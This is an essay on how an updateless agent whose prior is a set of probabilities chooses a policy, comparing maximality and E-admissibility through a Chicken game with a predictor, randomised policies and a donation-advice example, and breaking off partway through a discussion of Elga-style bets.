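# How an Updateless Agent Chooses a Policy When Its Prior Is a Set of Probabilities

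## Updateless choice, sets of priors and missing possibilities

An updateless agent follows the policy it judges best from its prior, whatever it has since observed. A policy specifies an action for every observation the agent might make. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before it observes anything. Most decision theory instead describes agents that observe something, revise their probabilities and then choose the action that looks best by the revised probabilities. Interest in updateless agents comes mainly from situations in which someone else can predict what the agent will do.

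Accounts of updateless choice usually assume that the prior is a single probability distribution, so one policy comes out best unless there is an exact tie. Many philosophers think that a reasonable agent's beliefs are often less definite than that, and they model such beliefs with a set of distributions. If an updateless agent's prior is a set, one policy may be best under some of the distributions and another policy under others, but the agent still has to commit to one. Few authors have directly addressed whether it needs a tie-breaking rule to do so, and of what kind.

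### Why choose policies from the prior

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) use a blackmail case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* to show the advantage of choosing policies. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher also has a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only when confident that the agent will pay.

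An agent that waits for the demand before asking what is best will pay, because the virus is already out and paying costs 100 million while refusing costs 150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that compares whole policies chooses to refuse, because the researcher never releases the virus against an agent with that policy. Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that an agent that selects policies can always choose to respond to each observation exactly as an updating agent would, but an updating agent cannot always behave like one that selects policies.

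The gain is in expectation under the prior, so the agent may still lose money. Dai (2009) works through a case called counterfactual mugging in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced what became updateless decision theory. If a fair coin lands heads, a predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Dai's agent starts with $100, so with a perfect predictor it ends up with $5,050 on average if its policy is to pay and $100 if its policy is to refuse. An agent that has seen heads gets nothing in return for paying. The updateless agent pays anyway, because under Dai's procedure it never rules out tails and recalculates.

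None of this requires an earlier commitment. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes an agent that never committed itself, wishes it had, and acts as though it had. The same paper uses "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection", with good reason, because an agent that conditions on its observation before ranking policies gains nothing by ranking them. In the blackmail case, it would compare "always pay" with "never pay" given that the virus is out, and would pay.

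### The Chicken game

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, study updateless choice with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. The players are a predictor and an agent called Alice. The predictor works out Alice's whole policy, picks its best reply and moves first. Alice sees that move and then makes her own. She gets 0 if she alone dares, −1 if she alone swerves, and −10 if both dare and crash.

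Two letters describe each of Alice's policies. The first is her move if she sees the predictor swerve, and the second is her move if she sees it dare. Under dd she always dares. Under ds she dares if the predictor swerves and swerves if it dares. A normal predictor will swerve if it foresees dd, since daring would mean a crash, and will dare if it foresees ds, since Alice will then swerve.

An Alice who updates cannot exploit this. Once the predictor has dared, she loses 10 if she dares and 1 if she swerves, so she swerves. The normal predictor predicts this and dares. Alice can get her best outcome only if she is disposed to dare even when the predictor has dared and they would crash.

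Being that kind of agent works well until Alice meets a predictor who dares no matter what. Macé and colleagues call this the crazy type, and they include predictors who dare by mistake or who wrongly expect Alice to swerve. In more realistic bargaining, its counterpart might be someone who has made a commitment on grounds of fairness that Alice never thought of. Alice cannot tell in advance which type she faces. Let p(C) be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

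| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| dd (always dare) | 0 | −10 | −10p(C) |
| ds (dare if it swerves, swerve if it dares) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The expected utility of dd is (1 − p(C)) × 0 + p(C) × (−10), which is −10p(C). The expected utility of ds is −1 for every p(C), because under ds both types dare and Alice swerves each time. So dd is better than ds when p(C) is below 1/10, equal to it at 1/10, and worse above 1/10.

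Alice can ignore her other two policies. If she always swerves, the normal predictor dares, and she gets −1 against either type, just as under ds. If she swerves when the predictor swerves and dares when it dares, the threat of a crash makes the normal predictor swerve, but she gives up the advantage by swerving too, and she still crashes into the crazy predictor.

This comparison depends on the prior probability of the crazy type, not the probability Alice would assign after seeing the predictor's move. The two can differ greatly. Suppose p(C) is 0.02 and Alice follows dd. Her expected utility is −0.2, against −1 for an Alice who updates. But if she sees the predictor dare, she can infer that it is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. She dares anyway and crashes, knowing that she will. An updateless agent accepts that outcome because the policy does well on average.

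### When the evidence does not fix a number

Alice's choice in the game depends on p(C), which raises the question of how she would arrive at a value for it. Sometimes the evidence is enough to settle a probability. Someone who has tossed a biased coin thousands of times and seen heads on 83% of the tosses should be about 83% confident of heads on the next one. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) contrasts this case with one in which a stranger on the street pulls three objects out of a bag. The first and third are tubes of toothpaste, one of ordinary size and one for travelling, and the second is a living jellyfish. There is no obvious basis for assigning a probability of 0.3, rather than 0.4 or 0.1, to the next object being toothpaste.

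The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that a person could rightly decline to give a number here. In a 1985 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he says that an exact judgement may be "unwarranted and arbitrary", and that a clear-headed person may refuse to make one. On this view, the refusal reflects the state of the evidence rather than a failure to introspect carefully enough.

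DiGiovanni, in *Should you go with your best guess?*, develops the point by asking whether a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause could give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. It could also restrain only the cautious developers, or come too early for the research done during it to be of much use. A person might weigh all this and still not conclude that a pause probably helps, that it probably harms, or that the two are equally likely. DiGiovanni argues that suspending judgement is then reasonable, and that it differs from judging the two equally likely. Suppose an open letter in favour of a pause, already signed by nearly 34,000 people, reaches 40,000 signatures. Anyone who had rated the two sides exactly equal should now lean towards a pause, but someone who had suspended judgement can take the new signatures into account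 and still have no view.

The usual model of such a state is a credal set (sometimes called a "representor"), a set of probability distributions that together represent the agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. One of its examples is an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3, and each gives yellow the remainder. The set preserves the fact that the probabilities of blue and yellow always add up to 2/3, which separate intervals for the two colors would lose. If the agent learns something, each member updates separately, but an updateless agent uses the set as it stood beforehand to choose its policy.

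Maximising expected utility does not select a policy when different policies are best under different distributions in the credal set. Troffaes (2018) compares several rules that decision theorists have proposed as replacements in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* formally defines two of the best known, maximality and E-admissibility. Maximality permits a policy unless a single alternative has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility permits a policy only if it maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the set.

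Critics of credal sets most often complain that a set replaces one arbitrary number with two. They ask why the committee's opinions should stop at 0.15 and not at 0.16. DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints are arbitrary. People judge plausibility by vague principles, so any exact model of those principles will draw a line that nothing justifies. But a set still goes less far beyond the evidence than a single number does.

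A related suggestion is to average the members of the set into one distribution, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. DiGiovanni answers that the weights would need a justification too, and that the considerations that failed to fix a probability will often fail to fix the weights. Equal weights are not neutral either. DiGiovanni borrows an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, about a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 in length. The chance that a side is shorter than 1/2 is 1/2 if belief is spread evenly over lengths, but 1/4 if it is spread evenly over the areas of the faces.

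Defenders of exact probabilities also point to forecasters, whose precise estimates of geopolitical events beat chance. DiGiovanni accepts their track record but doubts how far it extends to domains where nobody has had feedback. Alice's problem seems to belong to such a domain, because she has no data on past predictors to check her estimates against.

Unlike Levi and DiGiovanni, Elga argues that perfectly rational agents always have sharp probabilities. The argument is a variant of the Dutch book, in which a bettor accepts a series of bets over time that together leave it worse off than it needed to be. DiGiovanni replies that an agent with indeterminate beliefs can avoid such losses without acting against its own preferences. Whether it can do so in a principled way depends on how it chooses among the options its decision rule permits and whether it sticks to its choice.

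### Possibilities the prior leaves out

An agent may also lack an exact probability for a hypothesis because it has only just thought of the hypothesis. Macé and colleagues give the example of someone who discovers a crucial rule of a board game halfway through playing it. Until then, the player is unaware of the rule rather than uncertain about it, since an uncertain player would have considered the possibility and given it some probability.

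The difference matters because, as Pettigrew observes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities. A comment under *Open-minded updatelessness* gives an example of where the usual account fails. Suppose an agent has thought of only two possibilities, X and Y, and is certain that one of them is true. Then it thinks of a third, Z. Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for updating, never lowers a certainty, so the agent must stay certain of "X or Y" and give Z a probability of zero forever.

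In the Chicken game, suppose Alice has never conceived of a crazy predictor. Her prior contains only the normal type, and her best policy against that type is dd, which yields 0. Then the predictor dares, which her prior had ruled out, and she thinks of the crazy type for the first time.

A commenter on the post suggested, roughly, that Alice could have prepared by reserving some probability for "something I have not thought of". The reply was that she should include such a catch-all hypothesis, and that it might well save her from some bad commitments, but that she would still have to decide what to do once she became aware of a specific new possibility. The catch-all also brings back the trouble with numbers, because to use it in a calculation Alice needs a probability for it and an estimate of how dd and ds would fare if it were true, and she cannot describe what it contains. A reply in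 the discussion under *Cluelessness* gives reason to doubt that the unknown possibilities favour the two policies equally and so cancel out. Ignorance of which policy they favour is no evidence that they balance exactly, and each newly discovered consequence should shift one's beliefs about those still undiscovered.

Alice's problem is little easier after the discovery, because she now has to say what prior probability she should have given the crazy type all along. Macé and colleagues give the two types equal shares, which makes it 1/2, but only as an unrealistic illustration. They think it slightly more realistic for her to ask what evolutionary processes might have shaped the drivers she could meet, and how often those processes produce one who never gives way. Such reasoning can rule out extreme values but is unlikely to single out one number. A credal set lets her commit only to what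 the reasoning supports. *A case for ignoring unawareness*, however, argues that people can make decisions without giving unawareness any special treatment.

Macé and colleagues worry that competitive pressure might lead an advanced AI system to commit itself early, based on a prior with important gaps. They propose open-minded updatelessness. When an agent of this kind becomes aware of possibilities it had missed, it replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have started with. It then reconsiders its policy using the revised prior, without conditioning on what it has observed.

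The paper's model takes as given how the agent arrives at the rebuilt prior, and in the Chicken example this input is a single number. Suppose instead that Alice can only narrow the probability of the crazy type, p(C), to a range from 0.02 to 0.15. This range and the arithmetic that follows are not from the paper. Her credal set now contains one distribution for each value of p(C) in the range. The expected utility of ds is −1 at both ends of the range. The expected utility of dd is −0.2 at 0.02, which is better than ds by 0.8, and −1.5 at 0.15, which is worse by 0.5. Since dd is better for every value of p(C) below 0.1 and ds is better for every value above it, the instruction to follow the best policy no longer determines which one Alice should choose.

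## Which policies a set of priors rules out

Neither dd nor ds is best for every value of p(C) in Alice's range, but a set of priors can still exclude some policies. Maximality and E-admissibility use slightly different tests to decide which ones to exclude. Let M be the credal set, and let U_p(x) be the expected utility of policy x under a distribution p in M.

- x is maximal if there is no policy y such that U_p(y) > U_p(x) for every p in M.
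- x is E-admissible if there is some p in M such that U_p(x) ≥ U_p(y) for every policy y.

Policy y dominates policy x if y has higher expected utility than x under every prior p in M. Maximality permits exactly those policies that no other policy dominates.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) attributes the difference between maximality and E-admissibility to the order of the quantifiers. A policy x is maximal if, for each rival, x does at least as well under some p, which can differ from rival to rival. It is E-admissible if it does at least as well as every rival under a single p. Every E-admissible policy is therefore maximal, since the same p can be used for each rival. With only two policies, there is only one rival, so the rules agree, as Troffaes points out.

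Both definitions come from a literature that mostly leaves out predictors. Troffaes explicitly assumes that the state of the world does not depend on the decision. The state therefore cannot be the predictor's move, which depends on Alice's policy, but it can be the predictor's type, because nothing Alice does affects whether the predictor is normal or crazy. Each policy then has a fixed payoff against each type, which already includes the predictor's reply, and p only has to assign probabilities to the types.

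Both rules permit three of Alice's four policies. They exclude the policy of swerving if the predictor swerves and daring if it dares, because dd dominates it.

### A policy that no prior recommends

The rules lead to different choices if Alice has one more option, h, which is not part of the published game. It is worth −0.6 against a normal predictor and −5.6 against a crazy one, so its expected utility is −0.6 − 5p(C). The option could represent heavy bumpers that make a crash less bad but also make her threat to dare less convincing.

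| Policy | p(C) = 0.02 | p(C) = 0.10 | p(C) = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dd | −0.20 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| ds | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| h | −0.70 | −1.10 | −1.35 |
| Fair coin: dd on heads, ds on tails | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.25 |

Without the coin, h is maximal because neither dd nor ds dominates it. It is better than ds when p(C) is 0.02 and better than dd when p(C) is 0.15. But dd beats h whenever p(C) is below 0.12, and ds beats h whenever p(C) is above 0.08, so h is not the best policy at any value in Alice's range and E-admissibility rules it out.

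Troffaes gives a similar example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 2.35 however the coin lands. It is maximal, but at every probability in the range some other bet has a higher expected payoff.

The same example shows why policies should be compared under each distribution in the set, and not by their ranges of expected utility alone. One bet pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, and another pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. The second bet is better whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75, which is true of every distribution in the set, so it dominates the first. Interval dominance, a weaker rule, excludes an option only if its highest expected utility is below some rival's lowest. It permits the dominated bet because the two bets' ranges overlap heavily.

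### When the agent can randomise

Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin and follows dd on heads and ds on tails. Assume that the predictor foresees how the coin lands and responds to the resulting policy. (A predictor who responded to the randomising itself could change the payoffs.) Her expected utility is half of −10p(C) plus half of −1, or −0.5 − 5p(C). This is 0.1 more than the expected utility of h, whatever p(C) is, so the coin flip dominates h although neither dd nor ds does. Over Alice's range, any device that selects dd with a probability strictly between 0.375 and 0.7 also dominates h.

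This is an instance of a general theorem: if the agent can mix its policies in any proportions, and the credal set is closed and convex, then a policy is maximal if and only if it is E-admissible. A closed set includes its own boundary, and a convex set includes every weighted average of its members. Alice's set contains every value of p(C) from 0.02 to 0.15 inclusive, so it is both closed and convex. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, cites the result as Theorem 3.9.5 in Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), proves it again, and extends it to open credal sets when the mixtures come from finitely many options.

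Troffaes gives a short proof of one direction. An E-admissible policy x is best under some distribution p in the set. A mixture's expected utility under p is a weighted average of its components' expected utilities, and no component has a higher expected utility than x. The mixture therefore can't do better than x under p, so it doesn't dominate x.

For the other direction, Schervish and colleagues use separating hyperplanes. With finitely many policies and states there is a shorter route through the minimax theorem of game theory. Imagine a game about some policy x. A chooser selects a mixture m of the available policies, an opponent selects a distribution p from M, and the opponent pays the chooser the amount by which m beats x under p, which is U_p(m) − U_p(x). This amount is linear in m and linear in p, and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. Under those conditions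 it makes no difference who moves first:

max over m of min over p of [U_p(m) − U_p(x)] = min over p of max over m of [U_p(m) − U_p(x)]

Suppose x is not E-admissible. Then for any p the opponent announces, some policy beats x under p, so a chooser who moves second can always win something. Because M is closed and bounded, the chooser's best winnings have a smallest value d > 0. By the equation, the chooser can also secure d by moving first, so a single mixture beats x by at least d under every p in M. Therefore x is not maximal once mixtures are available.

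In Alice's case, with h as x, the opponent should announce p(C) = 0.1, where dd and ds each beat h by 0.1. The chooser's best opening move is the fair coin, which beats h by 0.1 everywhere, so both sides of the equation equal 0.1.

The theorem can fail when its conditions don't hold. Suppose Alice's credal set held only the two values 0.02 and 0.15, and consider a policy worth −0.3 − 6p(C). It is worth less than dd at 0.02 and less than ds at 0.15, so it is not E-admissible. To beat it at 0.02, a mixture of dd and ds must give dd a probability above 0.725, and to beat it at 0.15, the mixture must give dd less than 0.4. No mixture does both, so the policy is still maximal. If the set also includes the values between 0.02 and 0.15, the policy is E-admissible too, because at p(C) = 0.1 it is worth −0.9, while dd and ds are each worth −1.

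Schervish and colleagues give an example where the credal set is convex but neither closed nor open. One of their three options ties for best under a single distribution and is not best under any other. That distribution is at the edge of the set and gives the three states probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the set excludes it, the option is E-inadmissible, but no mixture dominates the option. Maximality permits the option whether or not the set contains that distribution.

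A missing boundary point will rarely matter, but convexity is a more serious assumption. A person who cannot say how far she endorses one distribution over another would be oddly confident if she rejected every blend of the two, which is a reason to accept convexity. However, a blend can have features that neither component has, as in the donor case below. Schervish and colleagues themselves treat convexity as uncontroversial only when the agent's utilities are precise.

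### Whether an unavailable mixture counts

If Alice has no coin, the two rules still differ on h. Levi (1999) argues for E-admissibility in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* using a choice between two gambles and doing nothing. One gamble wins $55 if a hypothesis H is true and loses $45 if it is false. The other wins $55 if H is false and loses $45 if it is true. The credal set contains every probability for H from 0 to 1, and utility is linear in money.

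Doing nothing is never best here, because the gamble on H has a positive expectation whenever the probability of H is above 0.45, and the gamble against H has a positive expectation whenever that probability is below 0.55. Levi then changes the stakes so that each gamble wins $45 or loses $55. Now both gambles have negative expectations when the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, so doing nothing is best in that range. E-admissibility permits doing nothing only in this second version, where it is sometimes best. Maximality permits it in both versions, because it compares the options two at a time and no option dominates another in either version.

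Levi objects that maximality discards relevant information. The credal set shows how much better or worse each gamble would be at each probability, but maximality keeps only the fact that neither gamble in any pair is better at every probability. He also argues that one should never judge an option fit to choose when no distribution one takes seriously makes it best, just as one should never judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible. Levi once allowed maximality in special cases but gave that up after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld.

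E-admissibility has its own drawback, which Levi acknowledges. It permits doing nothing when the only alternative is the gamble on H, and when the only alternative is the gamble against H, but not when both gambles are available. Maximality, by contrast, permits an option against all its rivals together whenever it permits the option against each one separately. Levi does not see E-admissibility's pattern as a problem, because an agent with indeterminate probabilities who does nothing in one of the pairwise choices has not judged that doing nothing is best. The pattern would be a sign of confusion only in someone who had a single probability in mind.

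Sure losses do not give a reason to prefer one rule over the other. Schervish and colleagues, who include Levi, call a bet favourable if a rule requires taking it when the only alternative is not betting. They show that, under either rule, no finite collection of favourable bets adds up to a guaranteed loss.

Walley thought it reasonable to assume that an agent can always randomise, in which case the dispute would hardly matter. Levi replied that if every mixture were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. He thought problems that offer all the mixtures were the exception.

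The disagreement is then about whether a mixture the agent cannot carry out counts against a policy. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) has an axiom, called mixingness, under which it does. Roughly, if some mixture of the options in a set is strictly desirable, the set must already contain a strictly desirable option. Together with the paper's other axioms, mixingness implies E-admissibility. In Alice's case, it means that if a mixture of dd and ds is better than h, she should reject h even when her only alternatives are dd and ds themselves. Anyone who thinks Alice has no reason to reject h unless she can randomize should reject the axiom.

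Elliott Thornley defends something close to Levi's position in the essay that won a 2026 competition on "cluelessness", which means being unable to say whether an act does more good than harm. Thornley argues that it is wrong to choose an option that is best under none of one's distributions, even without knowing which mixture dominates it. In one supporting case, a person choosing between A and B remembers that when she considered the same decision earlier, she found a third option that dominated B but not A. She cannot remember what it was, but choosing B still seems wrong. The case shows that an option can count against B even if the agent cannot identify it. But the forgotten option was available, unlike a mixture that Alice has no means of carrying out.

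Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report a different objection from Jesse Clifton, one of the judges. He considers being uniquely best under some distribution in the set "a very thin form of support", since the same option may look terrible under another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution, while leaving to campaign for a pause might be far better under another. Similarly, E-admissibility permits Alice's dd and excludes h, although at p(C) = 0.15 dd is worth −1.5 and h is worth −1.35. Clifton's objection is a reason not to treat E-admissibility as a strong recommendation, but it is no reason to choose h, since maximality gives h even thinner support.

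An agent that chooses whole policies can often avoid the dispute. The result of a coin toss is an observation, so a policy can depend on it. If Alice can see a toss in time, and every p in her set gives heads a probability of 1/2 regardless of the predictor's type, then "dd on heads, ds on tails" is already one of her policies. It dominates h, so maximality excludes h without an axiom about mixtures.

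Clifton also doubts that agents should prefer such mixtures at all. Once the coin has landed, the agent has to follow dd or ds, and it prefers neither to h, so its reason for tossing the coin seems to have disappeared. This is a real problem for an agent that reconsiders after the toss. An updateless agent evaluates the policy from before the toss, when tossing the coin is better than h under every p, and then carries it out.

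The coin does not help Alice make the choice she began with. At p(C) = 0.1, dd, ds and every mixture of them are worth −1 and tie for best, so every mixture is E-admissible. Randomising excludes h but adds infinitely many permissible policies.

### More policies than acts

An agent that can choose among k acts after each of n possible observations has k^n policies. Alice has two moves and two observations, so she has four policies. An agent with three acts and ten observations has 59,049.

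Every additional policy is a rival that might exclude others. Under both rules, a new rival can make a permissible policy impermissible but never the reverse. An agent may therefore find all its individual acts incomparable and still be able to exclude many of its policies. (Doing so by brute force takes some work. Troffaes counts n² − n pairwise comparisons for maximality among n options, which for 59,049 policies comes to about 3.5 billion. E-admissibility needs one linear program per policy.)

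Lukas Finnveden made the point about policies with an example in the discussion of *Winning isn't enough* (2024), by Clifton and DiGiovanni. A friend plans to give $1,000 to AI alignment research next week, but will give $2,000 if an adviser recommends the donation and nothing if the adviser advises against it. The adviser has no idea whether such donations do good or harm overall, but can do some research first. The research has a 50% chance of turning up a small consideration in favour and a 50% chance of turning up a small one against. Neither would settle whether the donations do good or harm overall.

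Suppose, for example, that each dollar donated has value v, and that the credal set contains every v from −1 to 1. A favourable finding raises v by 0.01 and an unfavourable one lowers it by 0.01. After a favourable finding, v could still be anything from −0.99 to 1.01, so both rules permit recommending the donation, advising against it, and saying nothing (which ties for best when v is zero). Both rules also permit all three after an unfavourable finding.

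Three acts and two findings give nine policies. The table shows their expected utilities, with rows for the act after a favourable finding and columns for the act after an unfavourable one.

| | Recommend | Say nothing | Advise against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommend** | 2000v | 1500v + 5 | 1000v + 10 |
| **Say nothing** | 1500v − 5 | 1000v | 500v + 5 |
| **Advise against** | 1000v − 10 | 500v − 5 | 0 |

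Conditional advice means recommending after a favourable finding and advising against after an unfavourable one. It is worth half of 2000(v + 0.01) plus half of zero, or 1000v + 10. Staying silent regardless of the finding is worth 1000v. Conditional advice therefore beats silence by 10 for every v, so silence is not permissible. The friend gives $1,000 on average under either policy, but conditional advice moves the money from the unfavourable case to the favourable one.

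Both rules exclude four of the nine policies: complete silence and the three that respond to the findings the wrong way round. Each of the other five is at least tied for best at some v. They include always recommending the donation and always advising against it. So the adviser learns that ignoring the research to stay neutral is a mistake, but not whether the friend should donate. The improvement is also small, 10 units on a policy whose value ranges from −990 to 1,010.

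This dominance depends heavily on the even odds. Suppose the probability q of a favourable finding could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, independently of v, and let v now be the midpoint between the two values the adviser might hold after the research. Conditional advice then beats silence by 1000v(2q − 1) + 10. At q = 0.6 and v = −1 this is −190, because the adviser would probably recommend the donation and so send extra money to something harmful. At q = 0.4 and v = 1 it is also −190, because the policy would probably take money away from something good. If v can be anything from −1 to 1, conditional advice dominates silence only if q stays strictly between 0.495 and 0.505.

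A commenter on Finnveden's example noticed that uneven odds would be harmless if the adviser knew them exactly. If q were 0.6, the friend could agree to give $1,667 after a favourable finding and nothing otherwise. The average donation would stay at $1,000, and the arrangement would beat silence by 8 for every v. This fix doesn't work for a range of odds, because no fixed amounts keep the average at $1,000 for every q in the range.

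With the range of odds, the two rules again give different results. For any particular q and v, some other policy is better than silence, because the value of a dollar differs by 0.02 between the two findings and so cannot be zero after both. E-admissibility therefore excludes silence, but maximality permits it because no single policy is better for every q and v.

Randomising does not help here, because the credal set is not convex. An equal blend of the distribution with q = 0.6 and v = −1 and the distribution with q = 0.4 and v = 1 makes a favourable finding more likely if donations are harmful. A favourable finding therefore lowers the expected value of a dollar from 0 to −0.19, and an unfavourable finding raises it to 0.19. The adviser may think that no reasonable person would interpret the research this way. But if the set has to contain all such blends, it also contains some under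 which a dollar's expected value is zero after either finding. Silence then ties for best, and both rules permit it.

### Side effects, and the number of reasonable priors

DiGiovanni did not dispute that conditional advice can beat silence for someone who has already done the research, but objected that this does not settle whether to do the research. Research takes time that could have gone to something else, and it has side effects. Suppose those side effects were worth anything from −50 to 50. Conditional advice would then be anywhere from 40 worse to 60 better than doing no research and saying nothing, so the two would be incomparable. Conditional advice would still dominate silence after the research, because the side effects are the same in both cases.

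DiGiovanni raised a similar doubt about the recommendation itself. Encouraging someone to put more money into a project has effects beyond enlarging the project. The adviser would need a favourable finding about everything the extra investment would lead to, which is a demanding requirement.

Finnveden agreed that side effects from research could change the result. Another commenter tried to remove them by supposing that the adviser spends five seconds looking up a new report's verdict and that any knock-on effects cancel out. Doing the research and saying nothing would then be as good as doing no research, and conditional advice would beat both. DiGiovanni replied that the objection was about how often real strategies are comparable, not whether they can be. That distinction seems right. The donor example proves that a wide credal set can exclude policies built from permissible acts, but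 whether it excludes many in practice depends on how many of their other effects the policies share.

Finnveden suspected that it might exclude a great deal. Consider a person who changes course on learning how farms slaughter shrimp but never on learning something that seems highly relevant to the long-run future. Is there any reasonable prior under which that whole pattern of responses does the most good? Finnveden suggested comparing the size of the set of reasonable priors with the size of the set of policies. If there were vastly more priors than policies, perhaps some prior would recommend each policy. If not, requiring a policy to be best under a reasonable prior would rule out many of them. (DiGiovanni denies that the prior which makes a policy best has to be one of the reasonable ones, which is a separate dispute.)

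The number of priors in a set does not determine which policies it rules out. In the donor example with even odds, the set contains infinitely many priors, one for each v from −1 to 1, and rules out four of the nine policies.

Few policies can be uniquely best under any prior in the set if the priors lie along a line between two distributions and there is no predictor. Without a predictor, what an act achieves after one observation does not depend on what the policy prescribes after another. As p moves along the line, the contribution of each of the k acts after a given observation changes at a constant rate, so the best act after that observation can change at most k − 1 times. Over n observations there are at most n(k − 1) changes, so at most n(k − 1) + 1 policies are ever uniquely best. With three acts and ten observations, that is 21 policies out of 59,049.

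But the priors in a credal set can also differ about each observation separately. Suppose the value of a dollar could be anything from −1 to 1 after a favourable finding and, independently, anything in the same range after an unfavourable one, with every combination included in the set. Each of the adviser's nine policies is then best, or tied for best, under at least one prior in the set, and neither rule excludes any of them.

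Finnveden had made a similar distinction. The donor argument works for people who can tell which way each new consideration points but cannot weigh it against everything else, and it fails for people who cannot tell which way it points.

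## Picking a permissible policy without a further reason

Alice's credal set leaves her with at least two policies, dd and ds. Perhaps she needs no rule for deciding between them. Clifton and DiGiovanni suggest this in a remark about Dynamic Strong Maximality, Sami Petersen's rule for agents who have imprecise beliefs and act over time. They write that the rule determines which plans are permissible, and "you just pick one". They add that an agent could then apply further principles, such as caution about the worst case, but they don't say that it has to.

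### The case for just picking

The remark is part of an argument about what coherence requires. Dutch books and related arguments show that an agent can suffer a sure loss unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some prior. They don't show which prior, or that the agent has to believe it. Alice meets this requirement with either policy, since each maximises expected utility at some value of p(C) in her range. So she doesn't need a tie-breaking rule to avoid a sure loss here.

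A free pick also leaves her beliefs unchanged. DiGiovanni's case for credal sets relies on the premise, repeated in *Permissive epistemology doesn't imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness*, that people should not narrow their beliefs arbitrarily. Alice can respect this premise and still commit to dd arbitrarily, because having to act doesn't require her to narrow her credal set. *Should you go with your best guess?* also rejects the inference that someone who had to choose, and did, must have had a hidden exact credence.

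If Alice waits for a better reason and has made no commitment when the predictor examines her, she is in the same position as an agent that updates. She gets −1 against either type, just as she would under ds.

### Picking without a tie

The idea that people can reasonably take an option without a reason to prefer it is much older than the debate about credal sets. *Picking and Choosing* (Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser 1977) distinguishes two ways of taking an option. A person chooses among options when the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them" (quoted in Cass Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*), and picks when there are no such differences. Ullmann-Margalit's example is a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans. Leibniz held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice needs a reason, but nobody concludes that the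 shopper shouldn't buy any soup.

Picking need not be trivial. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, defines it by the symmetry of the person's preferences, however much or little is at stake. If there is a treasure behind one of two identical doors and a person may open only one, they can only pick, even though the outcome matters a great deal.

Unlike these examples, Alice's case is not a tie, because a small bonus to one option would break a tie. If she were certain that p(C) was 0.1, dd and ds would both be worth −1, and adding 0.05 to dd, whichever type of predictor she meets, would make it better than ds. With her actual credal set, the same bonus makes dd worth −0.15 at one end of the range and −1.45 at the other. It is still worse than ds whenever p(C) is above 0.105, so ds remains permissible.

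The bonus for dd would have to exceed 0.5 to exclude ds, and a bonus for ds would have to exceed 0.8 to exclude dd. Between those limits, Alice may pick either policy, even though dd with the bonus is better than dd without it. So she can't be indifferent between ds and both versions of dd, because she would then have to be indifferent between the two versions as well.

So Alice can't use the shopper's excuse that the other can was no better, because she knows that the other policy is better under some members of her credal set. Some philosophers use a broader notion of picking that covers her. In *The Concept of Picking*, an agent picks when reasons fail to single out one option and the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses "Hard Cases", in which reasons support each of several options but don't settle which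 to take.

Picking in this broader sense is justified because Alice has used all the reasons she has, not because the policies are equally good. I think that is enough to defend her against the charge of irrationality, since a critic who says she should have picked the other policy has to rely on a value of p(C) that her evidence does not support over the alternatives. But it does not give her a reason to stop looking for further reasons, whereas the equal value of the options in the soup example would.

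### What a pick amounts to

Three philosophers have given accounts of what happens when someone with imprecise beliefs takes a permissible option. All three were responding to Elga's bets. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) presents a version about rain. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. A person whose probability of rain, r, ranges from 10% to 80% is offered A and then, moments later, B.

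| Plan | Expected value | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A only | 15 − 25r | 12.50 | 2.50 | −5.00 |
| Accept B only | 25r − 10 | −7.50 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Decline both | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

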